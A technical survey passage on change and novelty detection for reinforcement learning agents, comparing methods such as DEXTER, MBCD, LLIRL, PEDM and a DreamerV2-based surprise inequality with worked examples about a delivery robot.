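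When the observation was only noise, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 for one-step correlation and 0.83 for two-step correlation. DEXTER+C took an average of 20 and 28 steps, respectively, to raise an alarm. When noise was added to the observations in three simulated control tasks, DEXTER's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, and it beat the other detectors in 17 of 18 settings. Its AUROC was lower, from 0.51 to 0.70, when the noise altered the state itself in Reacher, a simulated arm. A model that predicts the next state from the action was usually better than DEXTER at detecting severe faults in the dynamics.

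The CUSUM in DEXTER+C would need changes before a lifelong agent could use it. It subtracts the average normal score at each step, so the sum has no downward drift when the environment is unchanged, and it will cross any threshold in a long enough run. Restarting the sum every episode, about 200 steps here, limits the problem. Subtracting slightly more than the average would create a downward drift. The published pseudocode also sets the threshold using sums that never reset to zero, although the running detector resets them. Resets can only make the sum larger, so code that follows the pseudocode would tend to exceed the 1% target.

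### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

DEXTER's statistics are slow to compute. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced all 794 of them with two: the mean of the window and a measure of how similar its last value is to the others,

k = s · exp(−d / σ²)

where d is the sum of squared differences between the last value and each earlier one, and s and σ are settings. Training took about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. Across Cartpole (a cart balancing a pole) and Reacher, the AUROC was on average about 5 points higher than DEXTER's for correlated noise in the observations and 9 points higher for correlated noise in the state. Part of this gain may come from tuning σ on 100 additional episodes.

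Neither statistic measures autocorrelation, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why the statistics detect correlated noise. They probably do so partly because correlation changes both. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten independent values has a standard deviation of 0.32, but this rises to 0.92 with a correlation of 0.95 between successive values. The expected value of d falls from 18 to about 4 because neighbouring values are closer together. Correlated noise therefore produces more extreme means and greater similarity, even though its magnitude hasn't changed.

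A detector may also raise an alarm about a new scene that the policy can handle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for robots that learned from demonstrations. Its detector, FIPER, trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful episodes. The score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which grows when observations are unfamiliar. Both networks use the policy's internal features instead of raw images, since anomalies in those features are a better sign of failure. FIPER raises an alarm only if the score is high and the policy's proposed actions are unusually uncertain. It therefore uses more than observations, but it still needs no model of what the actions do.

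FIPER's thresholds vary over the course of an episode because normal scores do too. A fixed threshold can flag this normal variation as a change. Mittag and colleagues showed this in a simulated lunar lander by labelling the last two thirds of normal episodes as "changed". The Mahalanobis score separated these parts from the first third with an AUROC of about 0.66, although the environment had not changed.

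Differences in episode length also complicate the claim that observation detectors give early warning. In many robot tests, successful episodes end as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed ones run to the time limit, so counting steps can separate them. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the balanced accuracy of FIPER with that of a clock that used no sensors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, scoring 0.97 against 0.71 on one. It was never significantly better on a measure that gives more credit to early alarms.

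When Li and colleagues looked only at episodes still running after a quarter of the maximum time, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data (guessing gives 0.5). New lamps change the observations immediately, but there is little evidence so far that observation detectors warn of failures early enough to be useful.

### Changes that observations miss

Autoencoders can reconstruct images that are nothing like the reference data. Suppose the ceiling and floor are always equally bright in the robot's reference images. An autoencoder can then store one brightness value and copy it to both outputs. If new lamps make both surfaces a hundred times brighter, the reconstruction error can still be zero. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear autoencoders have zero error at some points arbitrarily far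 from the training data, and finds similar failures in nonlinear ones.

In one example, researchers trained a network on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then constructed an image that resembled none of them. The network's reconstruction error on this image was 0.014, while its lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The researchers found the image by searching through the network's codes. Such failures did not appear with every random seed or choice of digits. A high reconstruction error is therefore better evidence that the environment has changed than a low error is that it has not.

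Other changes leave each observation looking normal. If the robot's camera feed starts to lag by ten steps, each image still shows an ordinary stretch of corridor. Mittag and colleagues point out that density scores cannot detect such a delay. A detector has to compare the image with earlier observations or with the robot's recent actions. Under a fixed policy, even these comparisons cannot reveal a change that affects only the reward.

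While an agent is still learning, its observations change even if the environment doesn't. Zhang and colleagues therefore re-estimate the mean and covariance from a moving window of recent data. This keeps the reference data up to date with the policy, but it can also hide gradual drift. If the lighting dims slowly enough, the estimates adapt to the darker images and the detector raises no alarm.

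## Comparing several learned models of the environment

A detector can recognise that the delivery robot's wheels are slipping by comparing the result of each action with a learned model's prediction. One view is that the agent should keep a library of such models, one for each task it has met, and check which best fits the recent transitions and rewards. If another model starts to fit better than the current one, an earlier task has probably returned, and the agent can reuse the policy it learned for that task. If none fits, the task is probably new.

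### Hidden modes

Choi, Yeung and Zhang proposed an early version of this view, the hidden-mode Markov decision process, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. A hidden-mode process consists of several ordinary Markov decision processes, called modes, that share their states and actions but may differ in T and R. The agent observes the state but never the mode. At each step the mode changes from m to n with a fixed probability X(m, n), whatever the agent does. In their example, a lift controller works in a building whose modes are morning rush, evening rush and quiet, and it can infer the current mode only from the requests it receives.

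Detection then means tracking a belief b(m), the probability of each mode given the data so far. After every transition, the update is

new b(n) ∝ Σₘ b(m) · Tₘ(s′ | s, a) · X(m, n)

Suppose the robot's floor is either dry or polished and switches with probability 0.01 per step. A short movement has probability 0.1 on the dry floor and 0.6 on the polished one. If the belief in the polished mode starts at 1%, three short movements in a row raise it to 72%. To separate modes that differ only in the reward function R, the update must also include the probability of the observed reward.

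One could also treat the mode as part of the hidden state in a general partially observable model, but that model has many more parameters to learn. With N states, M modes and K actions, it has M²N²K parameters, while the hidden-mode model has N²MK + M². In Choi and colleagues' traffic-light test problem, which has 8 states, three modes and two actions, the general model has 1,152 parameters and the hidden-mode model has 393. Their learning algorithm, however, must be given the number of modes in advance.

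### RL-CD

A lifelong agent can't know how many tasks it will meet. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced reinforcement learning with context detection (RL-CD), which starts with one model and adds others as necessary. Each model is partial, estimating T and R only from the transitions that occurred while it was active.

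At every step, each model m receives a quality eₘ for its prediction of the next state and the reward. The quality counts for more where the model has seen the same state and action often, so a model loses little for a poor guess about an unfamiliar corridor. RL-CD keeps a running score for each model,

Eₘ ← Eₘ + ρ(eₘ − Eₘ)

where ρ sets how quickly old predictions lose weight. The model with the highest score becomes active, and if even the highest score is below a threshold, RL-CD creates a new model. For example, let ρ be 0.1 and the threshold 0. If the active model scores 0.9 before the floor is polished and its quality is −0.5 at each step afterwards, its score falls below the threshold after ten steps.

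RL-CD counts transitions for each state and action, so it works only with finite sets of states and actions. Its threshold doesn't correspond to a particular false alarm rate, so the user has to find a good value by trial and error.

### LLIRL and the Chinese restaurant process

Wang, Chen and Dong (2020), in *Lifelong Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Online Bayesian Inference*, use Bayes' rule to decide between reusing a model and creating one. Their method, LLIRL, divides the agent's life into periods and assigns each period to a model. The prior for the assignment is the Chinese restaurant process, named after customers who arrive one at a time and either join an occupied table or start a new one. In period t, the prior probabilities are

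P(existing model l) = nₗ / (t − 1 + ζ)

P(new model) = ζ / (t − 1 + ζ)

where nₗ is the number of earlier periods assigned to model l. The concentration parameter ζ controls how readily new models appear. At ζ = 0 there is only ever one model, and as ζ grows without limit every period gets its own.

Suppose the robot has spent six periods on a dry floor and three on a polished one, and ζ = 1. At the start of the tenth period, it takes some random actions and computes how probable the results are under each model.

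| | Dry-floor model | Polished-floor model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of the results | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Posterior | 8% | 79% | 13% |

LLIRL therefore reuses the polished-floor model and the policy stored with it. If the building had a new carpet and the likelihood under the polished-floor model were only 0.002, the posteriors would be 27%, 27% and 45%, and LLIRL would create a new model.

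In practice the prior matters less than this example suggests. In one set of experiments, an episode of 100 steps gives 97 overlapping groups of four transitions, and LLIRL multiplies their likelihoods as if they were independent. If one model's log-likelihood is 0.1 higher for each group, the likelihood ratio is about 16,000 to 1, which no ordinary value of ζ would offset. Most transitions count four times because the groups overlap, so the posterior is overconfident. The likelihood for a new model comes from an untrained network and depends partly on its random starting weights.

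Wang and colleagues tested LLIRL on a point that moves to a goal inside a square, in an environment that changed 50 times. When the goal moved, LLIRL's average return was −11.4. The best alternative, a policy trained in advance to adapt quickly, got −20.3, and a single policy that kept learning got −33.8. Most of the improvement came from having a second model, since LLIRL with two models got −16.7. More models weren't always better. When obstacles moved instead of the goal, four models got −22.5 and five got −27.0.

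These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The main comparison uses whichever number of models did best on each task. Wang and colleagues also chose what LLIRL's models predicted based on what would change, using rewards when the goal moved and next states when the obstacles moved. They report returns but not how often LLIRL made a wrong assignment. LLIRL makes its assignment at the start of a period, so it identifies which task the agent faces but needs something else to determine when the task changed.

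### MBCD

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) presents model-based reinforcement learning context detection (MBCD), which makes the decision at every step and allows continuous states and actions.

Each task's model is an ensemble of five neural networks. Given the state and action, x, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every component of y, the next state and reward. MBCD merges the five outputs into one Gaussian, whose variance includes the noise the networks predict and the differences between their means. For example, two networks that predict 0.9 and 1.1, each with a variance of 0.01, give a merged mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.02. The means tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the merged variance is larger there and an error of the same size counts for less.

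MBCD runs a CUSUM for every known model k, which adds up the evidence for k against the current model z:

Wₖ ← max(0, Wₖ + ln( pₖ(y | x) / p_z(y | x) ))

A task that the agent has never met has no model to put in the numerator. MBCD uses a hypothetical Gaussian instead, with the current model's variance and a mean δ standard deviations away from the outcome that actually occurred. The evidence for a new task at each step then simplifies to

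½ Σᵢ (eᵢ² − δ²)

where eᵢ is the current model's error on component i, measured in its own predicted standard deviations. With one component and δ = 2, an error of 1 adds −1.5 and an error of 5 adds 10.5. Ten errors of 5 in a row would therefore pass a threshold of 100.

When any CUSUM exceeds the threshold h, MBCD switches to the model with the largest sum and resets all the sums. If that model is in the library, the agent also switches to the policy it trained for that task. If the task is new, MBCD creates a fresh ensemble and an empty data store, and the new policy starts as a copy of the current one. Each policy trains with SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on real transitions and transitions the ensemble simulates.

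Alegre and colleagues set the threshold at h = |ln α|, which guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α if the densities before and after the change are known. They chose h = 100 for a simulated robot, so α is about 10⁻⁴³, and h = 1,000 for a maze. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover the test for a new task, because the hypothetical Gaussian moves with each observation and the sum is no longer a true log-likelihood ratio. This makes little difference if the predictions are perfectly calibrated. At δ = 2, the guaranteed run length for h = 100 is then about e⁹⁸ steps instead of e¹⁰⁰. But learned models are not perfectly calibrated, so α is a poor guide to how often MBCD will raise false alarms in practice.

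### MBCD's experiments

Most of the experiments use Half-Cheetah, which has 17 observed quantities and six joints, with a reward for running at a target speed. Alegre and colleagues changed it by adding a headwind, by disabling a joint or reversing its torque, or by setting a new target speed between 1.5 and 2.5. They compared MBCD with SAC and with MBPO, which is nearly the same as MBCD with a single model and policy. In seven runs, MBCD and MBPO did about equally well while the tasks were new. Once earlier tasks began to return, at around step 160,000, MBCD was close to optimal, while MBPO and SAC had to relearn them. The CUSUM sums passed the threshold within a few steps of a change. By the first-order rule for delay, each step therefore supplied tens of nats of evidence, so these changes were very large compared with the models' errors.

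A second experiment, with 20 runs, changed the task every 25 steps after a period of training. MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an oracle that had the optimal policy for each task and switched to it immediately. In a third experiment, also with 20 runs, all the methods first trained for 60,000 steps, and then a different random joint failed every 100 steps. MBCD earned more reward than two meta-learning methods, which train one model in advance to adapt quickly, but the meta-learning methods' results varied less between runs.

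In the maze, the walls or the hidden goal moved. MBCD's reward stayed high across these changes. When the experimenters introduced tasks unlike those in training, its reward dipped briefly, while the meta-learning methods did poorly. Alegre and colleagues present nearly all of these results as reward curves, without a table of detection delays or a count of false alarms.

The formula for a new task implies that changes affecting few components of y should be hardest for MBCD to detect. In Half-Cheetah, y has 18 components, so with δ = 2 the squared errors must total more than 72 before the cumulative sum rises. A calibrated model gives 18 on average. A change that affects all 18 components needs to shift each by only 1.7 standard deviations, but a change that affects the reward alone must shift it by 7.3. MBCD still detected new target speeds, probably because the simulator has little randomness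 and a good model predicts its rewards with a very small standard deviation. The delivery robot's rewards depend on people, doors and lifts, so MBCD might take much longer to detect a moved drop-off point.

### When a model is still learning

A new model makes large errors because it has seen little data, and those errors can cause the CUSUM to signal another change that hasn't happened. MBCD therefore computes its statistics only after a warm-up in each new task, and it uses the disagreement within the ensemble to decide when the warm-up ends. This works if the networks' predictions differ wherever they are wrong, but five networks trained on the same few corridors can all make the same error.

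By the same formula, if a model's real errors are twice as large as the standard deviations it predicts, eᵢ² averages 4 and the sum for a new task has no downward drift at δ = 2. If they are 2.5 times as large, the sum rises by about 20 per step in Half-Cheetah. Raising the threshold then only delays the false alarm, since the sum reaches 100 in five steps and a million in about 49,000.

This probably explains MBCD's results in an independent test. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (2023) reports an attempt to tune MBCD's sensitivity on the evaluation data for Pendulum, a simulated pendulum in changing wind, by trying six values from 10 to 1,000,000. Even with this unfair advantage, MBCD "endlessly spawned new policies" in other environments, and the experimenters had to cap its library at seven models. On one wind sequence in Pendulum, MBCD's return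 was −349, better than MBPO's −603 but within the margin of error of plain SAC's −384.

Other methods correct mistakes in the library after they occur. *Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) puts each new model through a burn-in stage. Once the model has collected a set number of data points, the method compares its predictions with those of every older model and merges it with the closest one if their predictions are nearly the same. If the agent moves on to another task before the burn-in ends, the method merges the unfinished model with a neighbour. The robot might still create a model for a corridor it has simply never visited, but the method would later merge that model with an older one.

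A third remedy is to measure errors relative to their recent level. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) takes the prediction loss of a single learned model, subtracts the mean of the last 100 recorded losses, divides by their standard deviation, and runs a CUSUM on the result. Gradual changes due to learning also move the baseline, so only a sudden rise accumulates in the CUSUM. In three runs with a simulated walking robot, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no earlier false alarms. This is encouraging but limited evidence about false alarms. If these runs had 40,000 frames before the change, as in Yang's main comparison, the detector made only about 1,200 checks in total over that period. The detector also assumes that the model has largely finished learning, and its moving baseline can hide gradual drift, as can the moving window that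 Zhang and colleagues use for observations.

### Too few models or too many

MBCD used the same model for the headwind task as for the normal Half-Cheetah task. Alegre and colleagues argue that the wind barely altered the transitions, so one policy could work for both tasks without much loss. When Dick and colleagues ran MBCD on the same tasks, they found that using one model for both lowered its reward. Both outcomes are possible because MBCD compares the models' predictions, and similar predictions don't guarantee that the same policy is still best. For example, a slightly wider robot moves almost exactly as before, but it may no longer fit through the shortest route.

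A library can also end up with several models for one task. The Chinese restaurant process makes this more likely when the agent assigns every step separately, because it ignores the order of steps. A robot that was on the polished floor a moment ago gets the same prior as one that was there last month. Xu and colleagues count how often each task has followed the current one and add a bonus β to the count for staying. Suppose polished-floor steps have led to another polished-floor step 8 times and to a dry-floor step twice, with a weight of 1 for a new task and β = 10. The prior probability of staying is then 18/21, or 86%, compared with 73% without the bonus. The bonus makes a single odd transition less likely to cause a switch, but the agent also needs more evidence to recognize a real change.

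*Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (Ren, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) combines a similar "sticky" prior with a procedure that finds and removes spurious tasks, so it learns the number of tasks from the data. It still assumes a finite number of distinct tasks, but if the robot's tyres wear down a little each day, any division into tasks is arbitrary.

*BAPR* (2026) uses one policy for every case instead of separate policies. It assumes that the designer knows the possible changes and how to correct for each, for instance by reversing the steering command when the wires are crossed. A sticky filter over this finite list picks the correction. The filter weakens both the prior and the evidence by design, so its output is a score for making decisions, not the probability of each change. Unlike RL-CD and LLIRL, BAPR isn't designed to handle tasks that nobody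 listed in advance.

### The cost of a library

*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* identifies overhead as the main bottleneck for methods of this kind, and Dick and colleagues also criticize MBCD's overhead. With ten tasks in its library, MBCD evaluates 50 networks at every step. In its experiments, it also simulated 100,000 transitions every 250 steps, or 400 for each real transition.

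Some methods reduce the size of the model library. Xu and colleagues use Gaussian processes, which learn from little data, but the computation needed for prediction grows with the cube of the number of stored points. They therefore keep only a representative subset of points for each task. HyperCRL stores a short code for each task and a single fixed-size network that generates each task's model from its code. This saves memory, but the agent still has to work out which code applies.

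*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) replaces the library with one model of the whole world's dynamics, which the agent uses to plan for its current task's reward. This suits a robot whose drop-off point moves, or one that enters a new building. It doesn't suit a robot whose floor is dry one day and polished the next if the robot can't see the difference, because the same action in the same state then has two different results, and a single prediction can't match both.

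Yang also keeps a single model and responds to an alarm by discarding old data. Yang compared this response with continuing to train and with resetting the part of the model that predicts the dynamics, which imitates how MBCD creates a new model. All three agents started from the same trained model, and the discarding and resetting began at the known moment of the change. The table gives the mean return over three runs.

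| Change | Frames since change | Keep training | Reset the dynamics model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding data led to a faster recovery than resetting the dynamics model, though the two were about equal later on. After a milder change, a 50% increase in gravity, the agent that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded data levelled off at about 716. Gravity and motor strength never went back to normal, so the comparison doesn't test the main reason for having a library of models. When an old task returns, an agent that has discarded its old data must learn the task again, whereas MBCD can reload the model and policy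 within a few steps.

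## Measuring surprise against one trained model

A library of models helps an agent choose between policies. If the delivery robot is instead deployed with one frozen policy, it mainly needs to detect whether the building still behaves as its training environment did. One generative model of the training environment can be enough for this. The robot compares what happens with what the model predicted and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The alarm doesn't identify the new task, but the robot can respond by stopping, calling an operator or switching to a cautious fallback policy. These detectors differ mainly in how they score prediction errors and how they decide when a score is too large.

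### Sampled predictions with CUSUM

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). A quantile network takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns the matching quantile of its prediction, so 0.5 gives the median. Feeding it random numbers produces random samples from the predicted distribution. "Recurrent" means that the network has a memory of earlier observations. The detector works in three steps:

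1. For each feature of the observation, such as a joint angle, five separately trained networks each draw eight samples of the next value.
2. The anomaly score is the average absolute difference between these 40 samples and the value that actually occurs.
3. CUSUM runs on the scores.

The user has to choose CUSUM's threshold and its drift term, the amount it subtracts at each step. Danesh and Fern used a threshold of 0.01 and a drift term of 0.0018, but suitable values depend on how large the normal errors are in each environment.

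The networks predict from past observations and don't receive the agent's actions, so a policy that was still learning could trigger alarms.

Danesh and Fern also built a benchmark from seven simulated control tasks, with eight types of change. Four affect the sensors: added noise, a reading stuck at zero, a wrong scale factor and slow drift. The other four affect the dynamics: wind from the left or right, altered gravity, and altered body parts or engine power. The benchmark has 10,000 normal episodes for each task and 1,000 changed episodes for each type of change. It leaves out changes that make the agent fall or crash almost immediately, because these are trivial to detect and leave no time for a warning.

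When predicting one step ahead, RIQN had an average AUROC of at least 0.98 for sensor changes on six of the seven tasks, but only 0.78 to 0.87 for changes in dynamics. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, memory raised the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made slow sensor drift easier to detect, but made a sensor stuck at zero harder to detect.

RIQN's main weakness was false alarms, which it raised in 7% to 17% of normal steps. Its average delays were between 2.6 and 7.3 steps, but these are less impressive than they look, because a detector that raised alarms at random in 10% of steps would have an average delay of ten steps. Danesh and Fern conclude that false alarms need to fall by orders of magnitude, which will probably require a fundamentally different approach.

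### PEDM and the closest sample

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), does use the action. Like each model in MBCD's library, it is an ensemble of networks with Gaussian predictions. Each network m draws several samples ŝ, numbered k, and the score is the squared distance from the actual next state s′ to the closest sample:

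z = min over m and k of ‖s′ − ŝ⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

Taking the smallest distance makes the score less sensitive to ordinary randomness. Suppose the model predicts the robot's next position with a standard deviation of 1 cm and draws 40 samples. If the robot ends up 1 cm from the predicted mean, the average distance to the samples is about 1.2 cm, but the closest one is probably within a millimetre, so the score is nearly zero. If the robot ends up 5 cm from the mean, the closest sample is still about 2.8 cm away and the score is about 8. When the networks make different predictions in an unfamiliar corridor, their samples are widely scattered and one may land near the outcome by luck. PEDM is then less likely to raise a false alarm, but also less likely to detect a real change.

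In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the largest score among held-out normal transitions. If there are 9,999 of these and the next normal transition is statistically interchangeable with them, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring highest. Conformal prediction generalises this by choosing the threshold so that a new normal transition's score exceeds it with probability at most α. Prashant and colleagues apply it to transitions in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), using reconstruction errors from an ensemble of conditional autoencoders as the scores. The limit on false alarms holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will miss more changes. The limit no longer holds if the transitions stop being interchangeable, for example because the policy is still learning.

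A detector can also correctly detect a change and still be of little use for preventing accidents. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested PEDM on a simulated robot arm that moves a box to a target. In separate tests, they doubled the box's dimensions, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, started it near the table's edge or kept it moving. PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.90 across the five changes. A much simpler detector, which measured the distance to the nearest states in the training data, did equally well.

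Haider and colleagues then set the threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores and checked whether alarms came early enough that stopping the arm would prevent a dropped box. On average, PEDM was in time for 65% of the preventable accidents, but its false positive rate was 81% by this measure. For the moving box, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 but was in time for only 29% of the accidents. Many of the false alarms were wrong only as predictions of an accident. They would count as correct in a test of change detection, because the box really had changed.

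### A single calibrated network

PEDM needs many networks and samples, but a single network may be enough. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) began with a detector called ACTI, which uses two. One network predicts the next state from the current state, and the other predicts the current state from the next. Some transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and comparing the two likelihoods was meant to cancel out this difficulty.

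A version without the comparison, ACTI-Forward, uses only the forward network. Its AUROC did not differ significantly from the full version's, and it raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it instead. Its raw score is −log p(s′ | s, a), which is larger for less probable transitions. The detector subtracts the mean score for that step of the episode under normal conditions, divides by the corresponding standard deviation and takes the absolute value. It then averages the last 20 results. Because of the absolute value, unusually low scores also count as evidence of a change.

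Calibration and averaging account for much of the performance. In tests of the full ACTI detector at medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Calibrating each time step separately, instead of using one mean and standard deviation for all steps, shortened the delay by about 16 steps. ACTI also had a higher average AUROC than PEDM and took less than a hundredth of the time to score a transition.

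The threshold in these tests allowed alarms in about 5% of normal steps. It came from 20 normal episodes of at most 500 or 1,000 steps each, which is too little data to reliably set a threshold that allows one alarm per 10,000 steps. Calibration by time step also requires episodes that start in similar ways. A robot that runs for months without a reset would need calibration by something else, such as the time of day or its position on a route.

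### An alarm from inside a world model

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) aim to avoid choosing a threshold. They look for sudden, permanent changes to observations or dynamics that nobody anticipated during training. They don't monitor rewards because reward may not fall until it is too late to prevent harm.

Their main detector uses DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on experience the model generates. At each step, DreamerV2 combines the current image x with a summary h of its history to produce a probability distribution over a compressed code z. The detector also computes this distribution with one or both inputs missing, using h₀ for an empty history:

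- p(z | h, x) uses both the history and the image.
- p(z | h) uses only the history, so it is the model's prediction before it receives the image.
- p(z | h₀, x) uses only the image.
- p(z | h₀) uses neither.

It raises an alarm when the following inequality fails:

KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ] ≤ KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀) ] − KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left side is the model's surprise, which is how far the image moves the model's distribution from the one it predicted from the history. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to its final distribution with the image alone than with no input.

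For example, suppose there are 100 possible codes and the model assigns them equal probability when it has neither input. With both inputs, it assigns probability 1 to one code. Each divergence is then −ln of the probability that the reduced model assigned to that code.

| Situation | Probability from history alone | Probability from image alone | Left side | Right side | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
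| Normal driving | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.9 | No |
| Slight wheel slip | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | No |
| Severe wheel slip | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Unrecognisable image | 0.1 | 0.005 | 2.3 | −0.7 | Yes |

A change can therefore break the inequality in two ways. If the wheels slip badly, the robot reaches a familiar place that its history didn't predict, and the left side rises. If the image is unfamiliar, the model may infer the wrong code from the image alone, so the right side falls. A negative right side always causes an alarm because the left side is a divergence, which can't be negative.

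Zollicoffer and colleagues say that this method needs no threshold because the model recomputes both sides at every step. They argue that choosing a threshold by hand requires some idea of how large the changes will be, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can anticipate them.

### Results in MiniGrid, Atari and simulated robots

The experiments cover MiniGrid (a small grid world with a door and key), four Atari games, and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, which the agent sees as images. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained each agent in the normal environment, froze its policy and recorded 300 episodes for each change. They compared the inequality with RIQN, whose threshold and drift they tuned for each environment. The table gives selected results, with delays in steps.

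| Environment | Change | Delay, inequality | Delay, RIQN | AUROC, inequality | AUROC, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Movement actions reversed | Under 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| MiniGrid | Lava around the goal | 0.11 | Under 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Boxing | One arm disabled | 52.6 | 347.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Seaquest | Increasing gravity | 45.8 | 157.3 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Walker | Much longer thigh | Under 0.01 | 7.8 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
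| Cartpole | Much heavier pole | 49.2 | 5.8 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Quadruped | Much stiffer joints | 112.9 | 103.0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The inequality detected all 12 changes in the Atari games faster than RIQN did. In the DeepMind Control Suite, each method was faster for 12 of the 24 changes. But RIQN raised far more false alarms, with a false positive rate of 0.52 in MiniGrid and averages of 0.31 in the Atari games and 0.28 in the control tasks. The inequality's rate was at most 0.01 in every environment. RIQN's short delays on Cartpole mean little because its false positive rate there was as high as 0.68, and a detector that raises alarms so often will soon raise one after a change by chance.

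The inequality also ran about 500 times faster than RIQN in the Atari games and 1,300 times faster in the control tasks. It did less well with IRIS, a world model based on a transformer. For three changes to the Atari game Freeway, the delays were 2.8 to 13.4 steps, compared with under 0.01 with DreamerV2. The method doesn't work with world models that generate images without a latent code. For one of these, Zollicoffer and colleagues instead compared predicted images pixel by pixel, which requires a threshold.

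### Does the inequality avoid a threshold?

The inequality removes the need to choose a threshold, but the model's probabilities still set one implicitly. In the example with 100 codes, if the correct code has a probability of 0.5 given the image alone, an alarm occurs whenever its probability given the history is less than 0.02. This threshold is not chosen to achieve a particular false alarm rate.

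Suppose the robot enters a busy lobby where people move unpredictably. Sixty codes are equally likely given the robot's history, so each has a probability of 0.017. Whichever one occurs, the left side is 4.1 and the right side is still 3.9. The robot would raise an alarm at every step, although a crowded lobby is normal and the model's predictions are correct.

More generally, if all four distributions are exact and both sides are averaged over normal data, the left side is the information the image adds once the history is known, and the right side is the information the image gives by itself. The inequality holds on average if the history already contains much of what the image shows. This is often true of consecutive camera images, but it isn't guaranteed. Even when the inequality holds on average, it can still fail at many individual steps.

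Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their theoretical argument assumes a correct model with no remaining surprise. It also requires the model to favour the right code more when given only the image than when given no input. They describe the inequality as a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee, because divergences don't behave like ordinary distances and can violate it even when the environment hasn't changed.

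The measured false positive rate of at most 0.01 is good evidence for the environments tested. If that rate is per step, it may be too high for a robot that runs for months, and the user has no setting to lower it. A threshold also needn't require knowledge of future changes, because conformal prediction sets one from normal data alone. The nature of the change affects only how likely the detector is to catch it.

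The experiments don't show how much the right side of the inequality contributes. The AUROC figures use only the left side, and Zollicoffer and colleagues don't compare the inequality with a threshold on the same surprise score, set using normal data. The right side may even make the test miss small changes. DreamerV2's code has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. If the model gave all codes equal probability without inputs, and gave a single code probability 1 with both the history and the image, the first term on the right would be 111 nats. The prediction from the history could then be badly wrong without causing an alarm, provided the image alone identified the code well. This might partly explain the low false alarm rate. However, the quadruped's stiffer joints were hard to detect even from the surprise score alone, with an AUROC of 0.51.

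### States the model never learned

All these detectors can falsely report a change in the environment when the model meets something it hasn't learned. Haider and colleagues list too little exploration, insufficient learning and changes in the environment as causes of unfamiliar inputs. Early in DreamerV2's training, the inequality fails for ordinary images because the model can't yet predict them.

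Training can leave parts of an environment unseen. In MiniGrid, an agent that always walks from left to right through a door has little reason to look at the back of the door. When Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their detector with a disabled goal, it flagged the unfamiliar view through the door as a change. Its accuracy was 0.49, and rose to 0.91 when they trained the agent from both sides of the door. An operator could reduce such false alarms in the delivery robot by driving it through every corridor before deployment, but the training data would still lack rare events that can happen in the same building, such as a fire drill.

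DreamerV2 also predicts rewards, but the inequality uses only the distributions over its codes, so it can't detect a change in reward alone.

### DEEDEE and the case against a model

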